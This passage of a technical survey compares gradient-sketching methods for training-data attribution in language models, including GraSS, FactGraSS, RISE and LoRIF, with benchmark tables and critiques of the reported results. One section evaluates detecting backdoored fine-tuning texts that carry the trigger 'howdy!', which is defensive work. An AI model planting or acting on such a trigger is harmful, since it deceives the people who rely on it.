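where δ₁ is any small probability and C is an unspecified constant. Unlike the bound for a Gaussian matrix, this one depends on d, though only through a logarithm. For GPT-2's 124 million parameters and δ₁ = 0.01, the denominator is about 2,300, so the theorem is of little help in choosing k. QK's guarantee is weaker because each factor has to be accurate on its own. AFJL has no theorem. Schioppa also shows that the Fastfood transform, which earlier work had used to sketch gradients, fails for some inputs, because the length of the sketch again depends on a single Gaussian number.

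The experiments compared sketched and exact inner products between gradients of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The table gives the k needed to reach two levels of correlation, along with the time per gradient.

| Sketch | k for correlation 0.95 | k for correlation 0.99 | GPU time (ms) | TPU time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss | 1,024 | 8,192 | 123 | 8,997 |
| AFFD | 1,024 | 8,192 | 205 | 134 |
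| AFJL | 4,096 | 32,768 | 116 | 89 |
| QK | 16,384 | 131,072 | 82 | 64 |

On a TPU, AFJL is a hundred times faster than the older transform. On a GPU the two take about the same time, but AFJL uses less than half the memory. QK is the fastest at a given k, but it needs 16 times as many stored numbers as AFFD to reach the same accuracy.

These correlations are for plain inner products. Schioppa did not measure LDS, so the values of k in the table may be too small for scores that include an inverse curvature matrix.

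### What the sketches revealed about loss landscapes

The same sketches can shrink a Hessian. The Arnoldi iteration estimates its eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, and it must keep every earlier vector for numerical stability. A thousand such vectors take up 3 TB for the 770-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Schioppa ran the iteration on the sketched Hessian PHPᵀ with k of about a million, which reduced the storage for a thousand vectors to 4 GB. In an accuracy test, AFFD recovered the ten largest eigenvalues to within 5% with k = 1,024.

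Earlier studies of small networks had suggested that negative eigenvalues gradually disappear during training, and that a classifier with K classes develops K − 1 unusually large eigenvalues whose directions contain most of the gradient. Neither pattern held consistently when Schioppa fine-tuned language models. Negative eigenvalues shrank in GPT-2 and BART but remained substantial in RoBERTa. On a task with three classes, RoBERTa had six outlier eigenvalues instead of two, and the gradient's alignment with their directions was only 27%. The remaining negative eigenvalues are a practical reason to use the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian for influence scores.

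A third application was intrinsic dimension, the smallest k for which training within a random k-dimensional subspace reaches 90% of the full model's performance. Finding it normally takes many training runs, but Schioppa used a single run that starts with a small subspace and doubles its dimension whenever progress stalls. The intrinsic dimension of RoBERTa on a classification task was 8,192, in line with earlier work. For BART on news summarization, it was 17 to 34 million by one quality measure and about 134 million, the size of the entire model, by a stricter one. An earlier study of generation tasks had tested only up to 500,000 dimensions because of memory limits.

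Attribution does not necessarily need sketch dimensions this large, because a sketch only has to preserve comparisons between existing gradients, whereas a random subspace has to contain a well-trained model.

### GraSS: drop coordinates, then sketch

All three of these sketches process every coordinate of the gradient. GraSS, from Hu and colleagues, ignores most of them. It has two steps:

1. Keep a fixed subset of k′ coordinates, with k′ larger than k but far smaller than d.
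2. Compress those k′ numbers to k with a sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, usually with one nonzero per column, which makes it a count sketch.

Each step takes about k′ operations. On a ResNet-9 with 4.83 million parameters, Hu and colleagues used k′ = 32,768 and k up to 8,192:

| Method | Operations per gradient | ResNet-9, k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix | kd | 40 billion |
| Count sketch of the full gradient | d | 4.8 million |
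| GraSS | 2k′ | 66,000 |

Backpropagation still has to compute the gradient in the first place, and these counts leave that out.

Hu and colleagues justify the design with two kinds of sparsity, the first being exact zeros in per-example gradients. If a ReLU unit (which outputs zero for any negative input) is inactive for an example, every weight leading into it has zero gradient. Averaging over a batch destroys this pattern because different examples switch off different units. The count sketch can skip the zeros, which saves time without losing accuracy.

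The other is redundancy among parameters, which the mask in step 1 relies on. This mask discards nonzero entries, so it can lose information. The simplest mask picks coordinates at random. The learned version, called Selective Mask, gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to increase the correlation between the inner products of the masked gradients and those of the full gradients, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. After training, GraSS keeps the coordinates with the largest weights.

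### FactGraSS: mask before forming the gradient

GraSS needs the full gradient of each layer, which LoGra never builds. Putting a count sketch inside LoGra does not help either, because LoGra shortens each vector to about 64 entries, and with so few buckets many GPU threads have to update the same one at once. Hu and colleagues found that, even with custom code, the count sketch was faster than dense multiplication only with about 256 buckets or more.

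FactGraSS gets around both problems. For each token, it keeps a subset of the entries of the layer's input x_t and of the backpropagated gradient b_t. It then adds up the outer products of these short vectors over all tokens, which gives an exact block of the full gradient matrix, and applies a count sketch to the block. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a text of 1,000 tokens and k = 4,096, the costs are as follows if FactGraSS keeps 128 entries on each side:

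| Step | LoGra | FactGraSS |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten x_t and b_t | 524 million multiplications | 256,000 lookups |
| Outer products | 4 million multiplications | 16 million multiplications |
| Final sketch | none | 16,384 additions |

That is about 32 times less arithmetic, but the block contains only 0.1% of the layer's gradient, all from the same 128 inputs and 128 outputs.

### Accuracy and speed

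Hu and colleagues measured LDS with 50 retrained models per task. For the first three models below, they used TRAK with ten checkpoints and a sketch size of k = 8,192. For GPT-2, they used layer-by-layer influence functions with k = 4,096 per layer. Each cell shows LDS, with compression time in seconds in parentheses.

| Method | Small network, MNIST | ResNet-9, CIFAR-2 | Music Transformer | GPT-2, WikiText |
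|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask alone | 0.432 (0.15) | 0.424 (0.13) | 0.147 (0.52) | 0.239 (5.6) |
| Learned mask alone | 0.437 (0.15) | 0.429 (0.11) | 0.159 (0.43) | 0.227 (5.8) |
| Sparse transform alone | 0.436 (0.48) | 0.475 (17.5) | 0.386 (21.3) | 0.239 (136.5) |
| GraSS or FactGraSS, random mask | | 0.455 (0.40) | 0.341 (2.7) | 0.236 (6.3) |
| GraSS or FactGraSS, learned mask | | 0.458 (0.29) | 0.339 (2.7) | 0.238 (6.3) |
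| Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss, or LoGra for GPT-2 | 0.435 (2.4) | 0.475 (81.9) | 0.401 (269.9) | 0.234 (22.2) |

With a random mask, GraSS was about 200 times faster than the Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform on ResNet-9 and lost 4% of the LDS. On the Music Transformer, it was about 100 times faster and lost 15%. On GPT-2, FactGraSS was 3.5 times faster than LoGra with no loss of LDS.

Hu and colleagues obtained these scores by tuning the ridge term λ separately for each combination of model and compression method, using LDS on a tenth of the queries. This makes the comparison fair, but an analyst who cannot retrain models to compute LDS would have to choose λ another way and might see larger differences.

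For a larger test, they compressed gradients of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a billion tokens of web text. The table gives throughput in tokens per second.

| Sketch size per layer | Compression: LoGra | Compression: FactGraSS | Whole cache stage: LoGra | Whole cache stage: FactGraSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 27,292 | 72,218 | 7,307 | 8,584 |
| 1,024 | 27,255 | 72,684 | 7,478 | 8,594 |
| 4,096 | 26,863 | 73,811 | 7,367 | 8,681 |

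The reported throughput gain of up to 165% is for compression alone (the table's numbers give 165% to 175%). The whole cache stage, which includes running the model and saving the results, sped up by only 15% to 18%. At k = 4,096, a billion tokens take 32 hours instead of 38. Compression took only about 27% of LoGra's time, so even instant compression would raise throughput by no more than 38%.

The Llama experiment provides little evidence about accuracy. Hu and colleagues show one example, in which a prompt about data privacy retrieved a passage on jailed journalists that mentioned websites' privacy policies. They chose this passage from the top ten results after removing outliers with very large gradients.

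The same limit applies to later work on faster GPU code. In *FlashSketch*, Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci (2026) attribute the slowness of sparse sketches to memory traffic. Each input is added to a random location in the GPU's large, slow memory, and updates to the same location must happen one at a time. Their sketch divides inputs and outputs into blocks and computes each output block from only a few input blocks. The GPU can then build each output block in fast local memory and write it out once. If an output block uses too few input blocks, the sketch becomes unreliable for gradients whose magnitude is concentrated in one region.

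On the MNIST network, this code ran the sketching step of GraSS up to 3.2 times faster at the same LDS. Dwaraknath and colleagues also prove an accuracy guarantee, but it requires the number of nonzeros per column to grow with the number of directions the sketch must preserve, so it does not cover a sketch with one nonzero per column.

### Where masking discards signal

Random masking fails most clearly on the Music Transformer. A mask that kept 8,192 of the model's 13.3 million gradient coordinates reached an LDS of 0.147, against 0.386 for a count sketch of the full gradient at the same k. GraSS recovered most of the difference by keeping k′ = 524,288 coordinates before sketching, and reached 0.341 with k = 8,192. A count sketch of the full gradient still did better with half that k (0.353 at k = 4,096). Increasing k cannot restore the coordinates that the mask removed, so a disappointing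 result may call for a larger k′ instead.

The same pattern is milder in GPT-2. With 4,096 numbers per layer, the random mask alone matched every other method, but with 1,024 it scored 0.148, compared with 0.182 for LoGra.

If anything, sparse gradients make a random mask less accurate. Suppose two perpendicular gradients of length 1 have their weight spread evenly over the same 1% of coordinates. Only about 1% of the k′ coordinates that a random mask keeps will be nonzero, so the variance of the estimated inner product is about 100/k′, compared with 1/k′ for gradients spread evenly over all coordinates. The mask therefore needs a hundred times as many coordinates for the same accuracy.

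Real gradients can be that concentrated. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) reported that 1% of the components accounted for 99% of the gradient's norm in RoBERTa-Large on a classification task. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) reported that during reinforcement learning on math problems, the largest gradient entries of Qwen3-1.7B were concentrated in the coordinates with the highest Fisher information (the diagonal of the Fisher matrix).

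This makes it surprising that random masks work at all, and Hu and colleagues leave the reason unexplained. The inverse curvature matrix may be part of the reason. Suppose the curvature matrix is diagonal and two coordinates have average squared gradients of 100 and 1. In a plain inner product, the first typically contributes a hundred times as much as the second. An influence score divides each contribution by that coordinate's curvature plus λ, so with λ = 0.1 the contributions become 0.999 and 0.91. When coordinates count almost equally, a random subset represents the rest much better. If this explanation is right, random masks should do worse for plain gradient products than for influence scores.

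Other kinds of sparsity do not help a mask. *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023) found that a few tokens have large backpropagated gradients while most have gradients close to zero. But a weight matrix's gradient is a sum over all tokens, so a few large ones are enough to make most of its entries nonzero. Exact zeros are also rarer in GPT-2 and Llama than the ReLU example suggests, because their smoother activation functions seldom output exactly zero. FactGraSS is fast on these models because it discards entries rather than because it skips zeros.

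### Random or learned masks?

A learned mask does not do much better than a random one, as it should if a few coordinates carried most of the signal. Across the four models and three sketch sizes that Hu and colleagues tested, the learned mask alone had a higher LDS in nine of twelve comparisons, but never by more than 0.015. When a count sketch followed the mask, the learned version had a higher LDS in only five of nine comparisons.

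Li and colleagues got similar results on GPT-2 with their own implementation. At two storage budgets, FactGraSS scored 0.097 and 0.053 with random masks and 0.095 and 0.056 with learned ones, differences well within the margin of error. They also added masks to LoRIF, their method for storing projected gradients as low-rank factors. Neither mask clearly changed the LDS of 0.207 at the larger budget, but at the smaller one, LDS fell from 0.139 to 0.126 with a random mask and to 0.114 with a learned one. Masking made the projection and factorization steps 1.35 to 1.39 times faster but did not reduce storage, because the output size stayed the same.

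The learned mask may perform weakly because it is trained to preserve plain inner products. It therefore favors coordinates with large gradients, which the inverse curvature matrix gives less weight. A random mask is the sensible default because it needs no training and performs about as well.

Unlike projections, masks also keep each number in the sketch tied to one known parameter. This matters for models trained with Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, because Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradient sizes. A projection mixes parameters together, which makes it impossible to apply this division afterwards. For this reason, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used random masks in a method that follows each example's effect through the remaining Adam updates.

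Three models were trained on 512 short texts for 16 updates, and the training was then repeated 50 times, each time without one text. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss, averaged over 64 queries. Each masked score is an average over ten separate masks.

| Coordinates per layer in each mask | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
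| 8,192 | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| All | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory |

On GPT-2, the larger masks took 28 seconds, while the full gradients took 19 minutes. The small masks lost the most on the largest model, probably because they covered so little of it. Ten masks of 512 coordinates cover about 0.2% of GPT-2's largest layers but only 0.01% of OLMo's. A mask size that works on a small model may be too small for a large one, even when the number of training examples stays the same.

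## RISE: count sketches of the output layer alone

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISE (Readout Influence Sketching Estimator). RISE uses only the output layer, the matrix that converts a language model's last activation into a score for every possible next token. This is more drastic than a random mask, which keeps scattered coordinates from every layer. RISE needs only a forward pass, while the faster sketches still need a backward pass through the model.

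### Reading the gradient off a forward pass

At token position t, the model multiplies its last activation h_t by the output matrix W, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities for the next token. The prediction error r_t is the vector of these probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the actual next token and 0 elsewhere. In a vocabulary of three tokens, if the model assigns probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second token comes next, the error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). For the standard language-model loss, the gradient of W at this position is the outer product

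r_t h_tᵀ.

LoGra and TrackStar rely on the same structure. The forward pass provides both vectors in the output layer, but other layers need backpropagation to compute one of them.

For Pythia-1B, this gradient has 50,304 × 2,048 entries, or 103 million. Comparing two positions t and s doesn't require forming it, because the inner product of their gradients is

(r_t · r_s)(h_t · h_s).

The product is large only if the model made similar mistakes in similar contexts. Comparing two texts means summing this product over every pair of positions.

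Ran and colleagues chose the output layer because it has high gradient energy, the squared length of a layer's gradient. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the output layer had 27.8 times the energy of an average layer. The model has 64 layers, so the output layer held about 30% of the total energy. Last-layer activations also differ more from one another than middle-layer activations do, which helps to tell contexts apart.

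### A lexical and a semantic channel

The product r_t · r_s treats tokens as unrelated symbols. If the correct token is "cat" in one text and "kitten" in another, the two errors have their largest entries in different places and look almost unrelated. RISE therefore has a second, semantic channel that replaces r_t with

g_t = Wᵀr_t.

This is the probability-weighted average of the rows of W, minus the row for the correct token. Related tokens tend to have similar rows, so the errors on "cat" and "kitten" become similar too.

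For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", the lexical channel ranked "Cat food, blanket orders" above "Feline dozing on coverlet", and the semantic channel reversed that order. But g_t h_tᵀ would be the gradient of an extra square layer inserted just before W and initialized to the identity matrix, and is not the gradient of any weight in the actual model. The combined score is therefore a similarity measure built from quantities that appear in gradients, rather than an estimate of W's contribution to an influence score.

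### Keeping only the active tokens

Both channels start from a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, but most entries hardly affect an inner product. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.3, ten others have 0.04 each, and 50,000 more share the remaining 0.3. The correct token contributes 0.49 to the error's squared length, the ten contribute 0.016 in total, and the 50,000 contribute 0.000002 in total.

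Measurements on real models show the same concentration. Keeping the 128 most probable tokens plus the correct one preserved 99.6% of the error's energy with 0.24% of the vocabulary. Much of that energy is in the correct token alone, but among the other tokens, the 128 still preserved 95.9%. The semantic vectors had an average cosine of 0.993 with their full versions. In the retrieval tests, RISE set the number of tokens separately at each position, keeping the most probable ones until their probabilities added up to 0.92, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 256.

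### Combining the sketches

RISE processes each text in four steps:

1. At every position, apply a separate count sketch to r_t, h_t and g_t. One setting uses 128, 24 and 128 buckets.
2. Scale each of the three short vectors to length 1.
3. Form two outer products, one from the sketches of r_t and h_t and one from those of g_t and h_t.
4. Add up each product over all positions, join the two results with weights of 0.7 (lexical) and 1.0 (semantic), and scale the whole vector to length 1.

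With these bucket counts, a text takes up 24 × (128 + 128) = 6,144 numbers.

Step 2 changes what the score measures. At a position where the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the error has a length of about 0.01, and at one where it gives 0.01, the length is about 1. The second position therefore counts about a hundred times as much in the true gradient, but RISE counts both equally. As a result, a text can score highly because of tokens that the model already predicted well and would learn almost nothing from. Ran and colleagues note that the scaling introduces a bias that their variance bounds do not cover.

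Collisions affect the two channels differently. With 128 buckets, each bucket receives about 393 of Pythia's tokens, and the assignment is the same for every text. Since the correct token usually dominates the error, the sketch of r_t is often mostly one signed bucket. Two positions with different correct tokens then look like the same mistake, or opposite mistakes, about once in 128 pairs. The random signs make many of these errors cancel when a comparison involves many different tokens. But if a rare word in the query shares a bucket with a common token, the collision wrongly raises or lowers the scores of all texts full of that common token. In the semantic channel, the information is spread over many coordinates, so collisions cause small errors in most comparisons instead of rare large ones.

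Sketching the factors separately also has the drawback of two-sided projection. Suppose two positions have unrelated errors, and their activations have a cosine of 0.5. With 128 buckets for the errors and 24 for the activations, the estimated product has a standard deviation of about 0.05 before rescaling, compared with 0.018 for a one-sided sketch with the same 3,072 numbers.

Ran and colleagues calculate that RISE has 10 to 15 times less sketching variance than a random projection of the full gradient. Most of this reduction comes from estimating a smaller quantity. If the output layer has 30% of the gradient's energy, the variance falls to about 0.3², or 9%. If the cosine stays the same, the inner product also falls to about 30%, so the relative error doesn't change.

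### Retrieval tests

Ran and colleagues tested RISE on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 to 32 billion. Each of the three tasks has a pool of 5,000 texts:

- **Backdoor detection:** 438 texts contain the trigger "howdy!", and so do the queries.
- **Domain separation:** 500 texts are medical and the rest are about finance.
- **Data selection:** 500 texts are well written and the rest are junk, such as short fragments and lists of links.

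They ran each task on a model fine-tuned on the pool and on a pretrained model that had not been trained on it. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (auPRC), computed from only the K highest-ranked and K lowest-ranked texts. It is 1 when every correct text among these ranks above every incorrect one, so a list whose only correct text is in first place gets a perfect score.

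The table averages auPRC over several values of K and both versions of the model. BM25 and the general-purpose text-embedding model E5 do not use the model under study. RapidIn is a gradient-sketching method.

| Method | Backdoor | Medical | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.270 | 0.921 | 0.518 |
| E5 text embeddings | 0.349 | 0.968 | 0.590 |
| RapidIn, Pythia-6.9B | 0.475 | 0.881 | 0.854 |
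| TrackStar, Pythia-6.9B | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.476 |
| RISE, Pythia-6.9B | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.830 |
| RISE, Pythia-14M | 0.691 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| TrackStar, OLMo-3-32B | 0.735 | 0.955 | 0.706 |
| RISE, OLMo-3-32B | 0.999 | 0.906 | 0.842 |

RISE is the most consistent method, but the medical task does not require attribution, since E5 beats every gradient method on it. The backdoor result is also weaker evidence of attribution than it appears, because on Pythia-6.9B RISE scored 0.999 after fine-tuning and 0.996 before it. The fine-tuning texts cannot have influenced a model that had not yet been trained on them, so RISE was detecting texts that resemble the query. RapidIn's score, by contrast, rose from 0.103 before fine-tuning to 0.847 after.

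The TrackStar baseline in the main comparison is probably not the full method. In an ablation on Pythia-1B, a version without unit-length scaling or curvature correction had almost the same scores as that baseline. Chang and colleagues had found scaling to be the most important step, but in this ablation adding it helped on the medical task and hurt on the other two. At K = 5, the best TrackStar variants scored 0.672, 0.996 and 0.694 on the three tasks, while RISE scored 1.000, 0.989 and 0.847.

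### Index size and what sketching costs

Lin, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models*, introduced RapidIn, which compresses each gradient more than 200,000-fold and scans the stored vectors for each query. They report a speedup of more than 6,326 times. RapidIn compresses with OPORP, Li and Li's count sketch with equal-sized buckets, and Ran and colleagues let it keep 65,536 numbers per text. They compared index sizes on the backdoor task with the pretrained Pythia-1B, the setting in which RapidIn does poorly:

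| Method | Index | Time to build | auPRC, K = 5 | auPRC, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 128/24/128 buckets | 60.8 MB | 44 s | 0.996 | 0.939 |
| RISE, 64/12/64 buckets | 16.9 MB | 42 s | 0.965 | 0.865 |
| TrackStar | 163 MB | 116 s | 0.653 | 0.814 |
| RapidIn | 1.6 GB | 27 min | 0.190 | 0.115 |

Ran and colleagues report that RISE's indexes are up to 112 times smaller than RapidIn's, although the sizes in the table give about 95. On the medical task, RISE used larger sketches, with 256, 192 and 128 buckets, which makes 73,728 numbers per text, more than RapidIn's 65,536. The smallest indexes and the best accuracies therefore come from different settings. On OLMo-3-32B, where RapidIn ran out of GPU memory, RISE's backdoor indexes took up 6.2 to 41.9 MB.

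A small test on Pythia-14M, with 500 candidate texts, shows what the count sketch costs:

| Version | Index | auPRC, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the output layer | 12.88 GB | 0.844 |
| Lexical channel with active tokens, no sketch | 104 MB | 0.932 |
| Lexical channel with active tokens and count sketch | 3.7 MB | 0.738 |
| Both channels with count sketch | 6.2 MB | 0.969 |

Sketching lowered the lexical channel's score by a fifth, but adding the semantic channel raised the score above that of the unsketched lexical channel. Without an unsketched version of both channels to compare against, we don't know how sketching affects the complete method's score.

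Larger pools are harder for a small sketch. Ran and colleagues added a million web passages to the backdoor pool and searched it using RISE with OLMo-3-32B, storing only 352 numbers per text. On average, 5.9% of RISE's top ten results contained the trigger, compared with 3.0% for BM25. Among the top 100, the figures were 3.4% for RISE and 5.2% for BM25. Collisions are a likely reason for the low percentages, since the sketch has only 16 lexical buckets for about 100,000 vocabulary tokens. But the task is hard for any method, because only 0.046% of the texts in the pool are correct.

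### Training on the selected data

Ran and colleagues also tested whether RISE could choose useful training data. They used OLMo-3-32B to score 50,000 texts, a tenth of them well written, then trained Pythia-1B for 20 epochs on the 5,000 texts that each method ranked highest. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Selection method | Well-written texts selected | Perplexity on well-written text | Long-context task | Science questions |
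|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 36.71 | 2.14% | 26.88% |
| Random | 10.3% | 126.65 | 1.23% | 28.33% |
| BM25 | 63.8% | 7.50 | 2.34% | 27.30% |
| TrackStar | 65.1% | 6.63 | 2.54% | 26.37% |
| RISE | 87.6% | 2.33 | 4.10% | 26.62% |

RISE selected the cleanest data and gave the lowest perplexity. A perplexity of 2.33 is unusually low for a model of this size on ordinary unseen text, so the test texts may closely resemble the training texts. The introduction to the RISE paper reports "4.1×" higher accuracy on the long-context task, but the accuracy was actually 4.10%, which is 1.6 times TrackStar's. Scores on both downstream benchmarks stayed very low, and RISE did not improve the science results. Because one model scored the texts and a different one trained on them, this experiment supports RISE as a filter for data quality but does not test whether it finds the causes of a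 model's behavior.

### Can one part of the network stand in for the whole?

The argument from gradient energy is weak because, as with learned masks, the inverse curvature matrix gives large gradients less weight. If the curvature matrix is the empirical Fisher matrix, computed separately for each layer, a layer's average energy is the sum of its curvatures λ_j, and its average contribution to a training example's score with itself is its effective dimension. For example, a layer with curvature 100 in 100 directions has twice the energy of a layer with curvature 1 in 5,000 directions, but with λ = 0.1 the first contributes about 100 and the second about 4,500. Large gradients can also distort influence estimates. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) found that influence functions work poorly on tokens with large gradient norms and may overestimate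 their influence.

Schioppa argues against selecting layers. For 4,096 pairs of texts, he compared gradient products from single layers of GPT-2 with products of the full gradient. The correlation was 0.90 for the best layer, 0.38 for the sixth and 0.16 for the token embeddings, whereas a sketch of the full gradient with k = 8,192 reached 0.98. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its output layer, so the 0.16 probably also covers the output layer, which RISE relies on. But these correlations measure only agreement with the full gradient product.

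Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Select or Project?*, where they tested how well gradients match a paraphrase to its original training example. They paraphrased 988 examples from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model and compared each paraphrase's gradient with those of the original and four similar examples. They then used a greedy search to build a subset of the model's 113 weight matrices, each time adding the one that most improved retrieval.

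With paraphrased texts, the full gradient found the original 99.3% of the time and the best subset of matrices 99.8%, a difference of about five texts. In a harder version, the model wrote its own answer to each paraphrased prompt. The full gradient was then right 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, while the best subset reached about 36%. The search chose the matrices using the same queries it was tested on, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

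In the paraphrase test, random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly, but the selected subsets retrieved more originals. This largely resolves the disagreement with Schioppa. A subset can approximate the full gradient poorly and still be better at matching related texts, because some layers add noise to that comparison. Neither experiment measured which examples had changed the model's behavior.

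Hinterleitner and colleagues also found that selection took about 4 GPU hours, while projection took more than 900. But their smallest projection kept 1% of the parameters, about 12 million numbers per text, far more than the methods above would store. A subset with 5% of the parameters would take 60 million numbers per text, so an analyst with a large dataset would still have to compress it.

Ran and colleagues did test RISE against retrained models once, using 2,000 texts from the data-selection task. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 128 random halves of these texts, three times each, and computed the LDS:

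| Method | LDS | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.204 | 0.188 to 0.222 |
| TrackStar, full model | 0.178 | 0.161 to 0.195 |
| Cosine between last activations | 0.146 | 0.132 to 0.161 |
| TrackStar, output layer only | 0.053 | 0.035 to 0.072 |
| Random scores | 0.011 | −0.008 to 0.029 |

Restricting TrackStar to the output layer removed 70% of its LDS, about the same share that TRAK lost on CIFAR-10 when Park and colleagues used only last-layer features. The plain gradient of the output layer is therefore a poor substitute for the full gradient, even though that layer has the most energy. RISE does much better with the same layer, so its advantage must come from how it processes the layer's information, for instance from the semantic channel or from giving every token equal weight. The last activation also summarizes the computation of all earlier layers, which may explain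 why comparing activations alone reaches 0.146.

This result is encouraging for RISE, but it comes from one small model and one dataset. If most of the 2,000 texts were junk, as in the larger pool, a method could get part of its LDS just by separating good texts from junk, because models trained on random halves with more good texts would predict good text better. Ran and colleagues did not retrain the model without the texts that RISE ranked highest, so they did not test whether the behavior depends on those particular texts.

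## LoRIF: storing projected gradients as low-rank factors

RISE keeps its index small by using a single layer, whereas LoRIF (low-rank influence functions) covers every linear layer and saves space by storing the projected gradients as low-rank factors. Li and colleagues built it on LoGra, which projects each layer's gradient from two sides into a small matrix. After that projection, two resource requirements still grow with k, here the number of entries in one layer's projected matrix.

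One drawback of LoGra is that it has to load every stored gradient in its index for each batch of queries. When Li and colleagues timed it on GPT-2 with 233,000 training texts, loading took 96% of the 211-second total.

The other is the curvature matrix, which is k × k for each layer. GPT-2's largest layers have 3,072 × 768 weights. Shrinking each side fourfold leaves a 768 × 192 matrix, so k = 147,456, and the curvature matrix for one such layer takes 87 GB at four bytes per number. Doubling both sides of the projected matrix would make the curvature matrix sixteen times larger.

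### Rank-c factors

Many tokens in a text contribute similar outer products to a layer's gradient, so a few outer products can capture much of the sum. LoRIF therefore approximates the projected gradient G̃_i of training example i, a matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns, as

G̃_i ≈ u_i v_iᵀ,

where u_i and v_i have c columns each. It stores c(d_out + d_in) numbers instead of d_out · d_in. At rank one (c = 1), a 64 × 64 matrix shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 128. A few rounds of power iteration find the factors: the program multiplies a starting vector alternately by the matrix and its transpose, which turns it toward the matrix's strongest direction.

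The program can compare two gradients without rebuilding them. At rank one, their inner product is

(u_q · u_i)(v_q · v_i),

which takes about 128 multiplications for the 64 × 64 matrices instead of 4,096.

The low-rank approximation always drops the weaker part of a text's projected gradient, whereas a random sketch is right on average. Suppose a training text's projected gradient is a 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The best rank-one approximation keeps the 3 and drops the 1, which preserves 90% of the squared length. But if a query's gradient has a 1 in the second diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, its inner product with the text's gradient falls from 1 to 0.

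### Inverting the curvature matrix

To avoid the k × k matrix, LoRIF stacks a layer's n projected training gradients as the rows of a matrix G and computes a truncated singular value decomposition,

G ≈ U_r Σ_r V_rᵀ.

The r columns of V_r, v_1 to v_r, are the perpendicular directions in which the training gradients are largest overall. Σ_r is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ_j, and σ_j² is the curvature along v_j, summed over the training set. The program rebuilds G from the stored factors in batches, so the full matrix never has to fit in memory.

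LoGra's curvature matrix with its ridge is GᵀG + λI, which now becomes V_rΣ_r²V_rᵀ + λI. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, gives

(V_rΣ_r²V_rᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)I − (1/λ²) V_r (Σ_r⁻² + (1/λ)I)⁻¹ V_rᵀ.

The matrix in the middle is diagonal, so inverting it takes only r divisions. Multiplying everything out gives the layer's influence score:

I(i) ≈ (1/λ) [ g_qᵀg_i − Σ_j σ_j²/(σ_j² + λ) · (v_jᵀg_q)(v_jᵀg_i) ]

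LoRIF starts from the plain inner product and subtracts most of what steep directions contribute to it. The fraction it subtracts for direction j equals the amount that direction adds to the effective dimension.

A direction outside the top r gets the weight 1/λ, as if its curvature were zero. With λ = 1 and curvatures of 99, 3 and 0.1, the correct weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.91. Keeping the top two directions changes only the last weight, from 0.91 to 1. Keeping only the top one would also raise the second weight from 0.25 to 1, four times the correct value. So r must be large enough to include the directions whose curvature is comparable to λ or larger, but much flatter ones can be left out.

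For the layer with k = 147,456, V_r with r = 4,096 takes up 2.4 GB instead of 87 GB.

### What storage buys on GPT-2

Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2, using 232,585 training texts of 512 tokens each from Wikipedia articles. To measure LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the data and trained five models on each. In the table, f is the factor by which the projection shrinks each side of a layer, so a smaller f means a larger k. Query time is the total for all 487 queries.

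| Method | f | c | Storage | Query time | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, no stored gradients | | | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| Similarity of last activations | | | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s | 0.010 |
| Plain gradient product | 8 | | 575 GiB | 210 s | 0.058 |
| TrackStar | 8 | | 575 GiB | 241 s | 0.262 |
| LoGra | 8 | | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| TrackStar | 16 | | 144 GiB | 65 s | 0.180 |
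| LoGra | 16 | | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| TrackStar | 32 | | 36 GiB | 18 s | 0.134 |
| LoGra | 32 | | 36 GiB | 16 s | 0.137 |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 4 GiB | 3 s | 0.139 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.01, so LoRIF's score of 0.207 at 17 GiB is about the same as LoGra's 0.214 at 144 GiB. LoRIF's best score is higher than LoGra's, but LoRIF is also slower at that setting.

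Correcting for curvature affects LDS far more than any of these storage choices. The plain gradient product, which omits the curvature correction, uses the same 575 GiB as LoGra but gets less than a fifth of LoGra's LDS.

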